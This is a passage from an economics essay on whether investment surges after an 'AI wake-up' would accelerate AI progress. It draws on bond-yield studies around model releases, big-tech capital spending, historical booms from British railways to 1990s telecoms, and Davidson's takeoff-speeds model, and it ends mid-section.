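GATE assumes that investors have foresight, so it can't be used to test whether real investors do, but asset prices might provide evidence. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) explains that people have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in future, or if they think AI may kill everyone. Borrowers then have to offer higher rates to attract savings, so real interest rates should rise in either case.

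The standard economic model puts this roughly as follows:

**real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × expected growth of consumption − allowance for uncertainty**

The parameter γ (gamma) measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, each additional percentage point of expected growth adds one point to the interest rate. Raising expected growth from 2% to 10% would add eight points, and a 1% yearly risk of extinction would add one more. Uncertainty about future income lowers the interest rate, because people save more as a precaution.

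Long-term interest rates are a test of investors' foresight because they depend on expected growth over the whole life of a bond. If investors who had expected steady growth of 2% come to expect 2% for five years and 10% for the next five, average expected growth over the ten years rises from 2% to 6%. The yield on a ten-year bond should therefore rise by about four percentage points immediately, five years before the boom begins.

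Share prices are harder to interpret because, as Halperin told Roytburg, they reflect too many things at once. The two leading AI companies were still private, competition could keep the industry's profits low, and the higher interest rates that come with fast growth reduce the present value of future profits. Good news about AI could even lower Nvidia's share price. Halperin's rule of thumb for interest rates is the one-for-one relation above, so a forecast of about 10% growth implies real rates near 10%.

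Rates in 2026 were nowhere near that. Halperin and his colleagues argued in 2023 that investors did not expect transformative AI for decades. By September 2026 real rates were three to four percentage points higher than in 2021, and Halperin attributed some of the increase to spending on data centres. But central banks were holding rates exceptionally low in 2021 because of the pandemic, so much of the rise probably had nothing to do with AI. Heavy borrowing for data centres can also raise rates even if savers expect no boom.

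An expectation that AI will raise growth modestly would be almost impossible to detect in real interest rates. Halperin helped run a survey in which most respondents, from ordinary people to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. By his rule, that would raise real rates by half a point, which is small compared with how much they have changed in the past five years.

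### Bond yields around thirty model releases

Andrews and Farboodi avoided this difficulty by studying short periods in which news about AI arrived. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after.

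Yields fell around model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because some outsiders had already used the models, and lasted for about six weeks afterward.

Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often equally large changes occur by chance. They repeated the calculation on 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. They also adjusted for overlapping periods, since 16 of the 30 dates were in 2025, and for testing many bonds at once. A result as extreme as the real one would occur by chance about 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days on either side, and about 13% of the time over the full 30 days. The 30-day result is not convincing by the usual standards.

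The pattern is clearer when Andrews and Farboodi separate good news from bad, using public forecasts on the website Metaculus of when the first general AI will appear. The median forecast date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17, and a fall that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% of the time in the longer one. They found no significant change around the other 13.

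They tested the result against several other explanations. GPT-4, for example, came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, so a banking panic might have produced part of the effect. Leaving out any single date made little difference, but leaving out some combinations of two or three made the result statistically insignificant. The result largely held when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they drew the random dates from central-bank meetings or technology conferences. This is reasonably good evidence of a real effect, though the sample is small.

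The fall in yields is surprising because, by the argument about saving, faster AI progress should raise them. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that in a simple model with γ equal to 2, the average release lowered the consumption growth investors expected by 0.049 percentage points a year. Alternatively, it lowered the yearly probability they gave to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by twice as much. Over 30 releases, these changes add up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. The second figure can be right only if investors started with a yearly probability of at least 2.9%. Andrews and Farboodi find the numbers surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

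Halperin interprets the decline in yields as a sign that the releases disappointed investors on average. If so, yields should have fallen most around the 13 releases after which forecasters pushed back their expected date for general AI, but they fell most around the other 17. He can be right only if bond investors had expected more from those 17 models than Metaculus forecasters did, and nothing in the data suggests that.

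Andrews and Farboodi discuss three mechanisms by which good news about AI could lower yields. In a model by Caleb Maresca, the gains go to people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to earn less and therefore save more. In one by Ricardo Caballero, the gains go to wealthy households, which save much of them, and the extra savings push interest rates down. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. The price of insurance against a US default moved little around the releases, which is some evidence against this last explanation.

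These mechanisms weaken the case for using interest rates to gauge whether investors believe AI will transform the economy. If the first or second is at work, rates can fall even as more investors become convinced, so low rates would not prove that they doubt it. Other AI-related forces, such as companies competing for funds to build data centres, could push rates up.

None of the three explains why yields didn't rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Those releases may not have been very disappointing, and investors may have been responding to weaker good news rather than bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those dates, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

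### What companies' budgets imply

Bond prices depend on what savers in general believe, but a few executives decide whether to build data centres, and their beliefs may be quite different. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) tried to infer these executives' beliefs from the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

Wachter and Wachter assume that a company keeps adding equipment until the last unit earns just enough to cover its required return and depreciation. If the equipment becomes more productive, the company wants proportionally more of it. The growth in its equipment therefore shows how much its executives think productivity has risen. The required return cancels out of the calculation, so they don't have to estimate it.

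Before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion a year. If equipment loses 25% of its value each year and this spending only replaced the loss, they owned equipment worth $620 billion. Spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to about $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times that amount. In the first year the companies replace worn-out equipment and expand their stock to *m* times its old size. In the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock each year:

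**3.95 = 0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m**

Solving this gives *m* ≈ 2.7, meaning the companies are investing as if their AI equipment had become about 2.7 times as productive. Jessica Wachter stressed in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026) that this applies to AI capital, not the whole economy. Without any further boom, she and her brother Jonathan expect this productivity gain to add about 5% to GDP by 2030, a yearly effect comparable to that of the information-technology boom of the 1990s.

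Wachter and Wachter get much larger numbers by assuming that the same boom could happen again, with even odds in 2028 and in 2029. One repeat raises the total gain to about 20% of GDP, and two raise it to 58%. The even odds represent ignorance about the future and are not based on anything the companies have done. Only the factor of 2.7 comes from the investment data.

That factor is sensitive to its assumptions. About three-quarters of the $2,452 billion was spending forecast for 2026 and 2027, and none of the companies had issued formal guidance for 2027 when Wachter and Wachter presented their results in May 2026. If the companies expand at the end of the period instead of the beginning, the implied increase in productivity is between 3.4-fold and fivefold. Some of the money may also be a bet on a future boom, in which case the increase that executives think they have already seen is smaller.

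Executives can also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter note that companies in the late 1990s built far more optical-fibre capacity than later demand required, and that larger training runs may stop producing better AI. The industry could also build too much even if each company is responding sensibly to what its rivals are building. Wachter and Wachter therefore regard 2.7 as an upper limit on the true gain. They add that the boom had not yet appeared in productivity statistics, and that if it never does, it will have been the largest misallocation of capital in history.

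Their calculations also help explain why interest rates could be unremarkable despite such confident investment. Even after two further booms, the safe interest rate in their model is only about half a percentage point higher than it would be without AI. They put the chance of another boom after 2029 at just 4% a year. Savers can't count on one, and that uncertainty makes safe bonds more attractive. Executives could therefore be right about a very large change in their own industry even if the bond market shows no obvious sign of it.

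### What prices can reveal about recognition

A price changes when investors learn something they did not expect. Bond yields would not move when a new model came out if investors had foreseen every advance in AI, or if they were ignoring AI. The declines that Andrews and Farboodi found are hard to reconcile with either extreme. Investors seem to have been taking AI seriously and revising their views with each release, so their recognition of AI looks more gradual than sudden.

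The level of a price is harder to interpret, because it combines how large investors expect the change to be with how likely they think it is. By Halperin's rule, ignoring the allowance for uncertainty, a long-term rate half a point above normal could mean that everyone expects AI to add half a point to growth, or that they see a one-in-sixteen chance of it adding eight points. In the first case, investors might treat new evidence of automation as confirmation and change nothing, while in the second they might conclude that the unlikely outcome had become likely and rush to invest.

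Bond prices are also weak evidence about the people whose decisions matter most for wake-up. Large technology companies can pay for data centres out of their existing profits, whatever savers think of AI. Outside investors' opinions become important when data-centre budgets exceed those profits and the companies have to borrow or sell shares.

The companies' own budgets are better evidence on timing. They began to rise steeply before any gain appeared in productivity statistics, which counts against the strict version of Davidson's trigger. This does not show that the executives correctly foresaw the value of AI, since demonstrations or fear of competitors could equally have persuaded them to spend more.

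Early spending also limits what a later wake-up could add. If executives already invest as if their equipment were 2.7 times as productive, a productivity gain of that size would only justify what they have built. Investment would speed up further only if AI did better than they expected, or if its results persuaded people who have not yet invested.

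## How fast spending grew in earlier booms and mobilisations

Davidson had no example of AI spending after a wake-up, so he looked at industries and research fields that had expanded quickly. He calls the resulting estimates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Many of his examples are government programmes from the Second World War and the Cold War, when money was hardly a constraint. Private booms are closer to the hypothesis, because investors were responding to profits they had seen or expected.

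What the money bought also matters. A country at war can make ten times as many shells without making them any better, but extra spending on AI brings AGI forward only if it makes AI more capable.

### Wartime factories and Cold War laboratories

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives continuous growth rates, which the last two columns of this table convert:

| | Period | Continuous rate | Ordinary yearly growth | Doubling time |
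|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions output, most countries | Second World War | 20–45% | 22–57% | 1.5–3.5 years |
| Munitions output, United States | Second World War | up to 80% | up to 123% | 10 months |
| US defence research | 1950–1962 | 15% | 16% | 4.6 years |
| US civilian research | 1950–1966 | 17% | 19% | 4.1 years |
| US space research | 1954–1966 | 36% | 43% | 1.9 years |

Munitions output grew this fast partly because manufacturers refitted existing factories. Davidson points out that refitting won't work for the most advanced chips, which also have a far more complicated supply chain. A new chip factory takes two to five years to build. If the number of factories doubled in that time, chip output would grow at 14% to 35% a year, and he thinks even that is optimistic. The American figure of 80% is also a poor guide because US munitions production started from a smaller share of the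 economy than in other countries.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is a closer comparison. Its revenue grew at a continuous rate of 14% from 2011 to 2021, and at 29% in the last two of those years. But its workforce grew at only about 8%, and Davidson doubts that output could grow at 30% for long without faster hiring. TSMC can also take customers and staff from its rivals, which a whole industry cannot do. Davidson settled on a growth rate of about 22% for world chip output after wake-up, near the bottom of the wartime range.

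Of the research examples, space research grew fastest. Its spending rose 36% a year, or about 75-fold in twelve years, but the United States had been spending very little on space in 1954. Chip research already cost about $70 billion a year when Davidson wrote, so the same growth would take it past $5 trillion, more than twice what the world spent on all research. US defence research grew only sixfold in twelve years. Outside emergencies, the fields for which Davidson found estimates grew by 2% to 10% a year. His figure for growth in chip research after wake-up is 17% a year, the same as the rate for US civilian research in the 1950s and 1960s.

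Federal research spending peaked at 2% of US GDP in the 1960s and has since fallen to 0.6%, according to ITIF's *Government Funding the Unsung Hero of Innovation and Progress* (2025). ITIF also cites an estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens that non-defence research accounts for about a quarter of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War. Public research money therefore seems to improve technology, but the estimate covers eight decades, and money spent in a rush may achieve less than steady funding.

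Researchers can change fields much faster than funders can redirect budgets. Between January and June 2020, the number of papers about Covid-19 rose almost a hundredfold. Six months is too short to train many new scientists, so most of the authors must have come from other subjects. Davidson took this as evidence that scientists are able and willing to move to a new field when it becomes urgent. He thinks enough people in physics, materials science and finance could do useful work on chips for that field to double every three or four years.

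The hundredfold rise in papers overstates what researchers can achieve by switching fields, because the disease was new and the count started near zero. Paper counts also measure activity more than progress, and Davidson doubts that the newcomers contributed nearly as much as existing experts. A field can't keep growing this way, because the supply of people who can switch quickly runs out, and more people must then be trained before it can grow further.

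### The bomb, the moon and the oil crisis

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a Congressional Research Service report, compares three American crash programmes. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program achieved their goals, but most observers regard the energy programme as a disappointment.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, grew out of warnings by some scientists, from 1939, that Germany might be developing such a weapon. President Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942, just after the United States entered the war, and final approval that December. The decision rested on physics and fear of an enemy, and it needed no visible trigger, since no one had yet seen an atomic bomb.

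Very few people had to be convinced to fund the Manhattan Project. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for it while knowing almost nothing about the project. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final cost up to 1946 was $2.2 billion. Spending peaked at 0.4% of GDP.

Money clearly sped up the development of the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's managers were unsure which way of producing bomb fuel would work, so they paid for uranium enrichment in Tennessee and plutonium production in Washington State at the same time. A smaller budget might have forced them to try one and then the other. They tested a bomb in July 1945, two and a half years after Roosevelt gave the project final approval.

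Apollo also peaked at 0.4% of GDP, but public events triggered it. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, and then the first person into space, and Congress agreed in 1961 to fund a moon landing. Apollo's budget peaked in 1966, and astronauts landed on the moon in July 1969. These demonstrations did lead to funding, but they came from a rival and revealed a strategic threat. The programme paid for a new rocket, the Saturn V, a new spacecraft and a lunar lander, so the technology advanced along with the spending.

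The third programme, energy research, is more like economic wake-up, because the Arab oil embargo of 1973 made the value of new energy sources obvious to anyone who bought petrol. From 1975 to 1980 the US government spent an average of $7 billion a year on energy research, in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's yearly average. The results were much less impressive, which Stine attributes partly to goals. Apollo had to land people on the moon and bring them back, while the energy programme was supposed to provide variety, commercial success and a cleaner environment all at once. The new energy technologies also had to appeal to companies and households, whereas the government was the only customer for a bomb or a moon rocket.

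By 1986 oil prices had fallen sharply, and support for energy research had fallen with them. The government closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which it had set up to back large projects that industry considered too risky. Commercial AI is vulnerable in the same way, since its customers have many different purposes and can stop buying. A race between governments to build AGI would look more like Apollo, although AGI is a vaguer target than a moon landing.

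In all three programmes, funding rose rapidly and then fell rapidly. For the bomb and the moon landing, it fell because the work was done.

### Britain's railway booms

British investors were responding to profits when they poured money into railways in the mid-1840s. The mathematician Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, assembled economic historians' estimates of what they spent and what the railways earned:

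| Year | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Revenue per mile in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | £2,328 |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | £2,499 |
| 1846 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | £2,470 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | £2,129 |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | £1,833 |
| 1849 | £24.8 million | 4.2% | £1,890 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | £1,918 |

Spending on British railways rose almost ninefold between 1844 and 1847, a continuous growth rate of about 72% a year. That is more than three times the rate Davidson assumes for chip output after wake-up. Adjusted for the rise in wholesale prices, spending still grew about sevenfold. Railways already took 1% of GDP in 1844, so a small base doesn't explain the growth. At the peak in 1847, according to Odlyzko, the labourers building railways outnumbered the British Army by about two to one.

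The value of railways had become visible in their accounts. *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* (Campbell, 2010) describes how lower fares and a growing economy increased passenger numbers. Passenger receipts on the ten largest railways rose by 41% between 1843 and 1846. Established companies' dividends rose from 4.3% of invested capital at the start of 1843 to 7.2% by July 1847. Government bonds paid about 3%. Low interest rates also contributed to the surge in investment, so it was not purely a response to the technology.

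Investors also remembered an earlier boom, which *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes as wildly speculative but profitable. Encouraged by the success of a couple of early lines, they increased railway spending from £1.6 million in 1835 to £10.7 million in 1838, a continuous growth rate of about 63% a year. Spending was about 2% of GDP in both 1838 and 1839. Share prices had collapsed by then, and for years many shares were worth less than their owners had paid into them. But by 1844 the lines were earning decent returns, and the sceptics of the 1830s seemed to have been wrong. The success of the smaller boom thus helped cause the larger one, much as the spending loop in the wake-up hypothesis would suggest.

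Almost all the money for Britain's railway boom of the 1840s came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. A subscriber might put down £2 on a £50 share and owe the rest, which the company collected in instalments as construction went on. Because of these instalments, spending kept rising for two years after the prices of established railway shares peaked in August 1845. Even in 1850, when Parliament authorised only 8 miles of new railway, compared with 4,538 in 1846, investors were spending more than in any year before 1845. They preferred to finish even unpromising lines, because an abandoned line would earn nothing.

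The railway network grew from 2,148 miles in 1844 to 6,621 in 1850, much faster than traffic did. Revenue per mile fell by about 27% between 1845 and 1848, while a poor harvest and a financial crisis made matters worse. By the end of 1850, shares in established railways had lost more than half their peak value, and their dividends had fallen to 2.9%.

Odlyzko and Campbell disagree about whether investors should have foreseen this. Odlyzko argues that investors ignored reliable figures showing there would not be enough traffic for so many lines. Campbell compared the prices of railway shares with those of other companies' shares in each of 417 weeks. He found that railway shares were significantly more expensive for between 31 and 110 weeks, depending on the method, when he allowed only for current dividends and risk. The difference disappeared when he also allowed for how dividends later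 changed, so he concludes that there was no bubble in the economist's sense.

Campbell's result is weak evidence that the investment itself was sound. His sample contains railways that were already running in 1843, not the new projects that took so much of the money. He also allows for later dividends, which investors could not have known at the time, though share prices did start to fall almost two years before dividends did. Shareholders may have valued the existing lines sensibly while promoters built far too many new ones.

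The railways outlasted the boom. By 1860 there were more than 10,000 miles of railway, and total revenue was twice that of 1850. Revenue per mile had recovered to its 1845 level by 1856. Many people then and since have called the network inefficient. Odlyzko (2016) agrees that the process was wasteful but thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced a worse result, because few people understood how railways affected economic growth.

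It is less clear that the boom made railways better. A rough measure is the cost per mile of line, calculated by dividing the capital added in a period by the track added. This was about £38,500 for 1835 to 1845 and £37,600 for 1845 to 1850, so the surge in spending hardly changed it. In the 1850s, after spending had dropped, the cost fell to about £26,800, although prices in general were higher. Engineers may have been applying what they had learned during the boom, or the later lines may have been easier to build.

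AI differs from railways in a way that favours the hypothesis. Adding more chips to a training run can make the resulting AI more capable, even if each chip is no better than before, whereas laying more track doesn't make a train faster.

### American telecommunications in the 1990s

The American telecommunications boom was smaller than the railway boom and just as short. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates it from 1997 to 2000. Wachter and Wachter put peak spending at about 1.5% of GDP, a level that AI spending by five companies was expected to pass in 2026.

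The telecom boom began because the Internet increased demand for capacity and new rules let more companies supply it. Gasman (2005) notes that equipment makers were already booming in the mid-1990s, when lawmakers only seemed about to relax the old regulations, which they did in 1996. The companies acted on an expected change, as investors with foresight would.

Real US business investment in information technology, including computers and software, grew by an average of 24% a year between 1995 and 2000. That is a continuous rate of about 22%, which happens to match Davidson's guess for chip output. Investment then fell by almost 11% in 2001. The boom had several causes. *What investment patterns across equipment and industries tell us* attributes much of the growth in spending on computers and software to the Internet and to preparations for the year 2000, when companies feared that old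 programs would misread the date. The final surge, in 2000, probably came from communications companies that overestimated their future profits.

Private investors funded the construction through shares and loans, and some of the building was visibly wasteful. Charles Gerena reported for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that so many companies were digging up the same streets in Washington, D.C., to lay cables side by side that the mayor temporarily banned new trenches.

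The duplication may have been less widespread than it looked. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the long-distance cable routes that companies owned from those they leased or swapped. If two companies each build a 1,000-mile route and then swap half their capacity, each can advertise 2,000 miles, though together they built only 2,000. Counting only owned routes, the paper finds that the companies did not build too much. But Odlyzko regards about $100 billion of spending on American long-distance networks as wasted. Part of the disagreement may come from counting routes rather than fibre, since a route can be worth building even if the company lays far more fibre along it than anyone needs.

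The cables stayed in the ground after their owners failed, and new owners bought them cheaply. The consultancy Caslon cites an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that US companies sold more than $30 billion of telecommunications infrastructure abroad for $4 billion between 2000 and 2004. A buyer who pays 13 cents on the dollar can charge low prices and still make money. Overbuilding can therefore help the users of a technology even when it ruins the people who financed it.

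The boom is weak evidence that spending accelerates technical progress. Couper and colleagues describe a change in technology and regulation that set off the investment. The money spread the technology quickly and may also have sped up the next round of invention, but we can't tell whether it did from the size and timing of the spending.

### What set investors off

Investors do not always respond to what a technology can do. Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated the telephone in 1876, but three years later shares in his company with a face value of $100 sold for only $50. Then the telegraph company Western Union settled its legal dispute with Bell's company and agreed to stay out of the telephone business. Within months, the last of these shares sold for $600. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, infer that investors had doubted whether the company could survive such a powerful competitor.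 The telephone hadn't suddenly improved, but it was clearer who would profit from it. Although the share price jumped, the company raised only $430,000 from selling 2,000 shares, so this was hardly a surge in spending.

Aviation is a better example of the kind of trigger Davidson expects. Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, and afterwards 127 companies connected with aircraft and airlines sold shares to the public. A demonstration can also scare people off, as the *Hindenburg* disaster did with airships.

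Investors' response to electric lighting depended heavily on where they were. In 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company and rarely traded their shares. In London, where small investors could easily buy and sell shares on credit, companies using Brush's system and similar ones set off a boom, raising £7 million in the first five months of 1882. That May, shares in the main Brush company lost £600,000 in value in three days.

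The London boom appears to have held electric lighting back. After the crash, Parliament passed a law, encouraged by the gas companies, that slowed its spread. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, much of London stayed dark well into the 1890s while Paris and New York were lit, and British engineers lost years of practice. Britain ended up with less electric lighting than the United States, despite having the same technology and a more excited public. A comparison of so few cities can't prove that the crash was to blame, particularly as gas companies had their own reasons to lobby. Still, a surge in investment can hold a technology back if it provokes a political reaction.

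### The surges that never happened

Every case so far is on record because people spent heavily. They are reasonable cases for Davidson's purpose, since he wanted to know how fast an industry or a research field can grow when people try hard. But they cannot show how often a valuable new technology attracts a surge in spending. Goldfarb and Kirsch liken generalising from them to studying only the diets of winning racehorses, which cannot show whether diet explains the wins because the losers may have eaten the same food.

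To avoid it, they studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, whether or not investors had become excited about them, and later tested their conclusions on 30 more recent ones. Visible usefulness helps but isn't enough to cause a bubble. The laser and polyester were both important, but neither produced a boom and bust in share prices. Bubbles were more likely when it was unclear how anyone would make money from an invention, when the public could buy shares in companies devoted to it, when there was a good story to tell, and when many inexperienced investors were in the market.

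This is the best available check on the belief that obvious value quickly attracts large sums of money, but it measures share prices, and the wake-up hypothesis is about spending. A large chemical company could use its profits to invest heavily in a new fibre without its share price rising sharply, and speculators can bid up existing shares without funding any new factories.

People also forget booms that ended well. Odlyzko found that most standard histories of financial manias omit or misdescribe the British railway boom of the 1830s. One historian, whose book is among the best known, said he was interested only in booms that led to a crisis. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes another boom that is little known, though it added about as much track as the famous one of the 1840s.

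PBS's *With market bubbles, what goes up doesn’t always come down* reports that William Goetzmann studied a broad sample of stock markets and found that a boom makes a crash more likely, but that the chance remains low. Even after markets had doubled in a single year, most did not lose all they had gained. His findings cover whole national markets, where a bad bet on one technology matters less, so they are weak evidence about any particular industry. But they are a reason not to assume that investment surges normally end as they did for the railways of the 1840s and the telecommunications companies of the 1990s.

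## How extra spending becomes more capable AI

Extra spending can raise all three factors in effective compute: the budget of the largest training run, computation per dollar and software efficiency. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives Davidson's guesses about how fast spending in each area would grow after wake-up, all as continuous rates:

| | Recent growth when Davidson wrote | After wake-up |
|---|---|---|
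| World spending on chips | 6–18% | 22% |
| Share of the world's chips in the largest training run | about 150% (2012–2018) | 75%, up to a cap |
| Spending on chip research | 4–5% | 17% |
| Spending on software research | about 20% | 25% |

The 22% figure is an average of the rough ranges that Davidson drew from TSMC, wartime munitions and chip-factory construction. He would be surprised by a value below 10%, or by one above 40%, because output would then double in less than 21 months.

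Of the four rates, only the one for chip research rises several-fold. Software research was already growing almost as fast as Davidson expected after wake-up. He expected the share of chips in the largest run to rise more slowly than it had been, because he thought engineers would find it harder to spread a run efficiently over many more chips and manufacturers might struggle to switch from other chips to AI chips.

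### Putting more of the world's chips into one run

The budget of the largest training run is the world's spending on chips multiplied by the share that goes into that run. The growth rates of these two factors initially add up to 97% a year, compounded continuously, which multiplies the budget by about 2.6 each year. Once the share reaches its cap, the budget can grow only as fast as chip production, at 22% a year.

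Davidson is inconsistent about how fast the share grows. In his chapter on investment, it rises about tenfold every two years, a continuously compounded rate of 110%. In his summary, it triples every year, which is the same rate, but he gives the rate as 72%. A rate of 72% or 75% only doubles the share each year. The cap is the same in either case, so the error mainly affects timing. A tenfold rise takes about three years at 75% and two years at 110%, so the largest run reaches the same size a year earlier at the higher rate.

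The cap is 10% of the computation that the world's chips could do in a year, which a developer would reach by using 30% of them for four months. Drew Lohn, a researcher at the Georgetown think tank CSET, estimated for Davidson that the world's separate graphics processors could do about 2 × 10^28 FLOP a year. The largest publicly known training run in July 2022 had used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the cap was about a thousand times higher. Including the processors in phones and other devices raised the cap to ten thousand times the size of that run.

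This unused room could allow a very sudden jump in training computation. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson imagines one company buying most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and training a system with a hundred times more computation than any before it, without anyone having to build a factory first. But a developer can use the room only once. If companies concentrate their chips early because they foresee AI's value, less room remains when automation becomes visible. Davidson expected the room to shrink to between tenfold and a hundredfold by 2030.

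It seems to have shrunk that far already. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100 equivalents, a common unit based on an Nvidia chip. According to the specification in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, one H100 can do almost 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Twenty million could do about 6 × 10^29 operations in a year, which is thirty times Lohn's estimate for graphics processors. The cap would then be 6 × 10^28.

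The largest training run whose size Epoch AI lists is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the cap is 120 times higher. If another developer has since done a run five times larger, in line with the recent trend, the cap is about 25 times higher than that run. These figures assume every chip works at full speed all year, which never happens, so the real room for growth is smaller.

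A single developer would still find it hard to reach the cap. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025 for all their work. One company would need about as much as all three had, and have to devote it to one run for four months. The leading companies' share may grow quickly over the next few years. After that, they can scale up only as fast as the world makes chips, unless AI transforms the economy enough to pay for much more.

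Developers use most of their research computing before the final training run. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI describe that run as the last step of a long exploration, in which companies test ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. A company that doubled its computing budget might put most of the addition into this exploration. The largest run would then grow more slowly than the budget, while research on algorithms would speed up.

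### What research buys

Davidson needed to know how much more progress a given increase in research would bring. He used a model from growth economics in which progress depends on all the research done so far:

**growth of efficiency = r × growth of cumulative research**

The return to research, *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of past research doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling that total makes efficiency four times as high.

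For chips, Davidson estimated *r* by dividing the growth of computation per dollar by the growth of cumulative research spending. For graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, 28% divided by 5.4% gives 5.2, which means that doubling cumulative research spending would increase computation per dollar about 37-fold. The same method gives 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018, so the returns seem to have fallen. Even 4.3 is unusually high, since an estimate of *r* for the economy as a whole is only about one third.

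The evidence on software is much worse. One study found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition system, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, which means efficiency grew 52% a year. Tamay Besiroglu found that research effort in the same field, measured by the number of people publishing papers, grew about 20% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of about 2.5.

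Davidson halved this to 1.25. He followed Cotra, who argued that researchers can improve quickly on a standard test because they see at once whether an idea worked, and that nobody has such a test for AGI. With *r* at 1.25, doubling all past software research makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient. The halving is a judgement, and Davidson calculates that using 2.5 instead would bring AGI forward by about three years.

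In this model, each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last, about 14% more if the return is 5.2 and 74% more if it is 1.25. Davidson also makes the returns fall towards zero as chips and algorithms approach their physical limits, which makes progress harder than the historical figures alone would suggest.

Doubling the number of researchers in a given year may also not double their output, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Davidson roughly guesses that doubling the effort in a year yields about 1.6 times the progress. This does not change his long-run forecast, because if duplication also held back past research, each useful contribution must have been worth more than he thought, and the two corrections cancel. But duplication does mean that a sudden increase in spending takes longer to have an effect.

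### Why new research money takes years to matter

Even a large increase in the chip research budget is small compared with the decades of spending before it. Suppose the world spends $70 billion a year on chip research, and this has been growing at 5% a year for a long time. Past spending then totals $1.4 trillion, or 20 times the current year's. If wake-up raises the growth rate to 17%, spending in the first year will be only about $4.5 billion higher than it would have been without wake-up. That adds 0.3% to the total, and computation per dollar ends the year less than 2% above what it would otherwise have been.

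The effect builds up over the following years:

| Years after wake-up | Spending that year | Total spent so far | Growth of the total | Growth of computation per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $70 billion | $1.4 trillion | 5% | 26% |
| 5 | $164 billion | $2.0 trillion | 8% | 44% |
| 10 | $383 billion | $3.2 trillion | 12% | 61% |
| 20 | $2.1 trillion | $13.3 trillion | 16% | 82% |

This agrees with Davidson's calculation, in which growth of the total passes 10% only after about eight years. If the total grew at 17%, computation per dollar would grow at 88%, doubling every nine or ten months. The total may never grow that fast, because spending on chip research is limited. Davidson's summary assumes a limit of 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion a year, which spending would reach after 16 years. The full report uses a limit of 3%.

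A sudden jump in spending would work much faster than a rise in its growth rate. If the world doubled spending on chip research overnight, from $70 billion to $140 billion a year, the cumulative total would immediately start growing at 10%, a pace that would otherwise take more than seven years to reach. But Davidson was not sure that the field could use that much money well.

The lag also depends on which research is counted. Davidson's $70 billion covers all semiconductor research. Companies had spent far less on designing chips for AI, so new spending on that could soon exceed all their earlier spending. He thinks AI chip design is a better guide to the next few years, when designers can adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI. Over longer periods, progress needs new processes and materials, so semiconductor research as a whole matters more. His forecast may therefore be too slow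 at first and too fast later.

Software research has a shorter history than chip research and has grown faster, so its lag is small. After steady growth of 20% a year, past spending adds up to only five times the current year's, so an extra dollar raises the total by a larger percentage than it does in chip research. But wake-up raises spending growth only from 20% to 25% a year, so the eventual gain in efficiency growth is also small, from 25% to 31% a year.

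### Adding up the channels

A continuous growth rate of 230.3% is a tenfold increase each year, so dividing by 2.303 converts growth rates into orders of magnitude. At first, Davidson's figures for the training budget, computation per dollar and software give:

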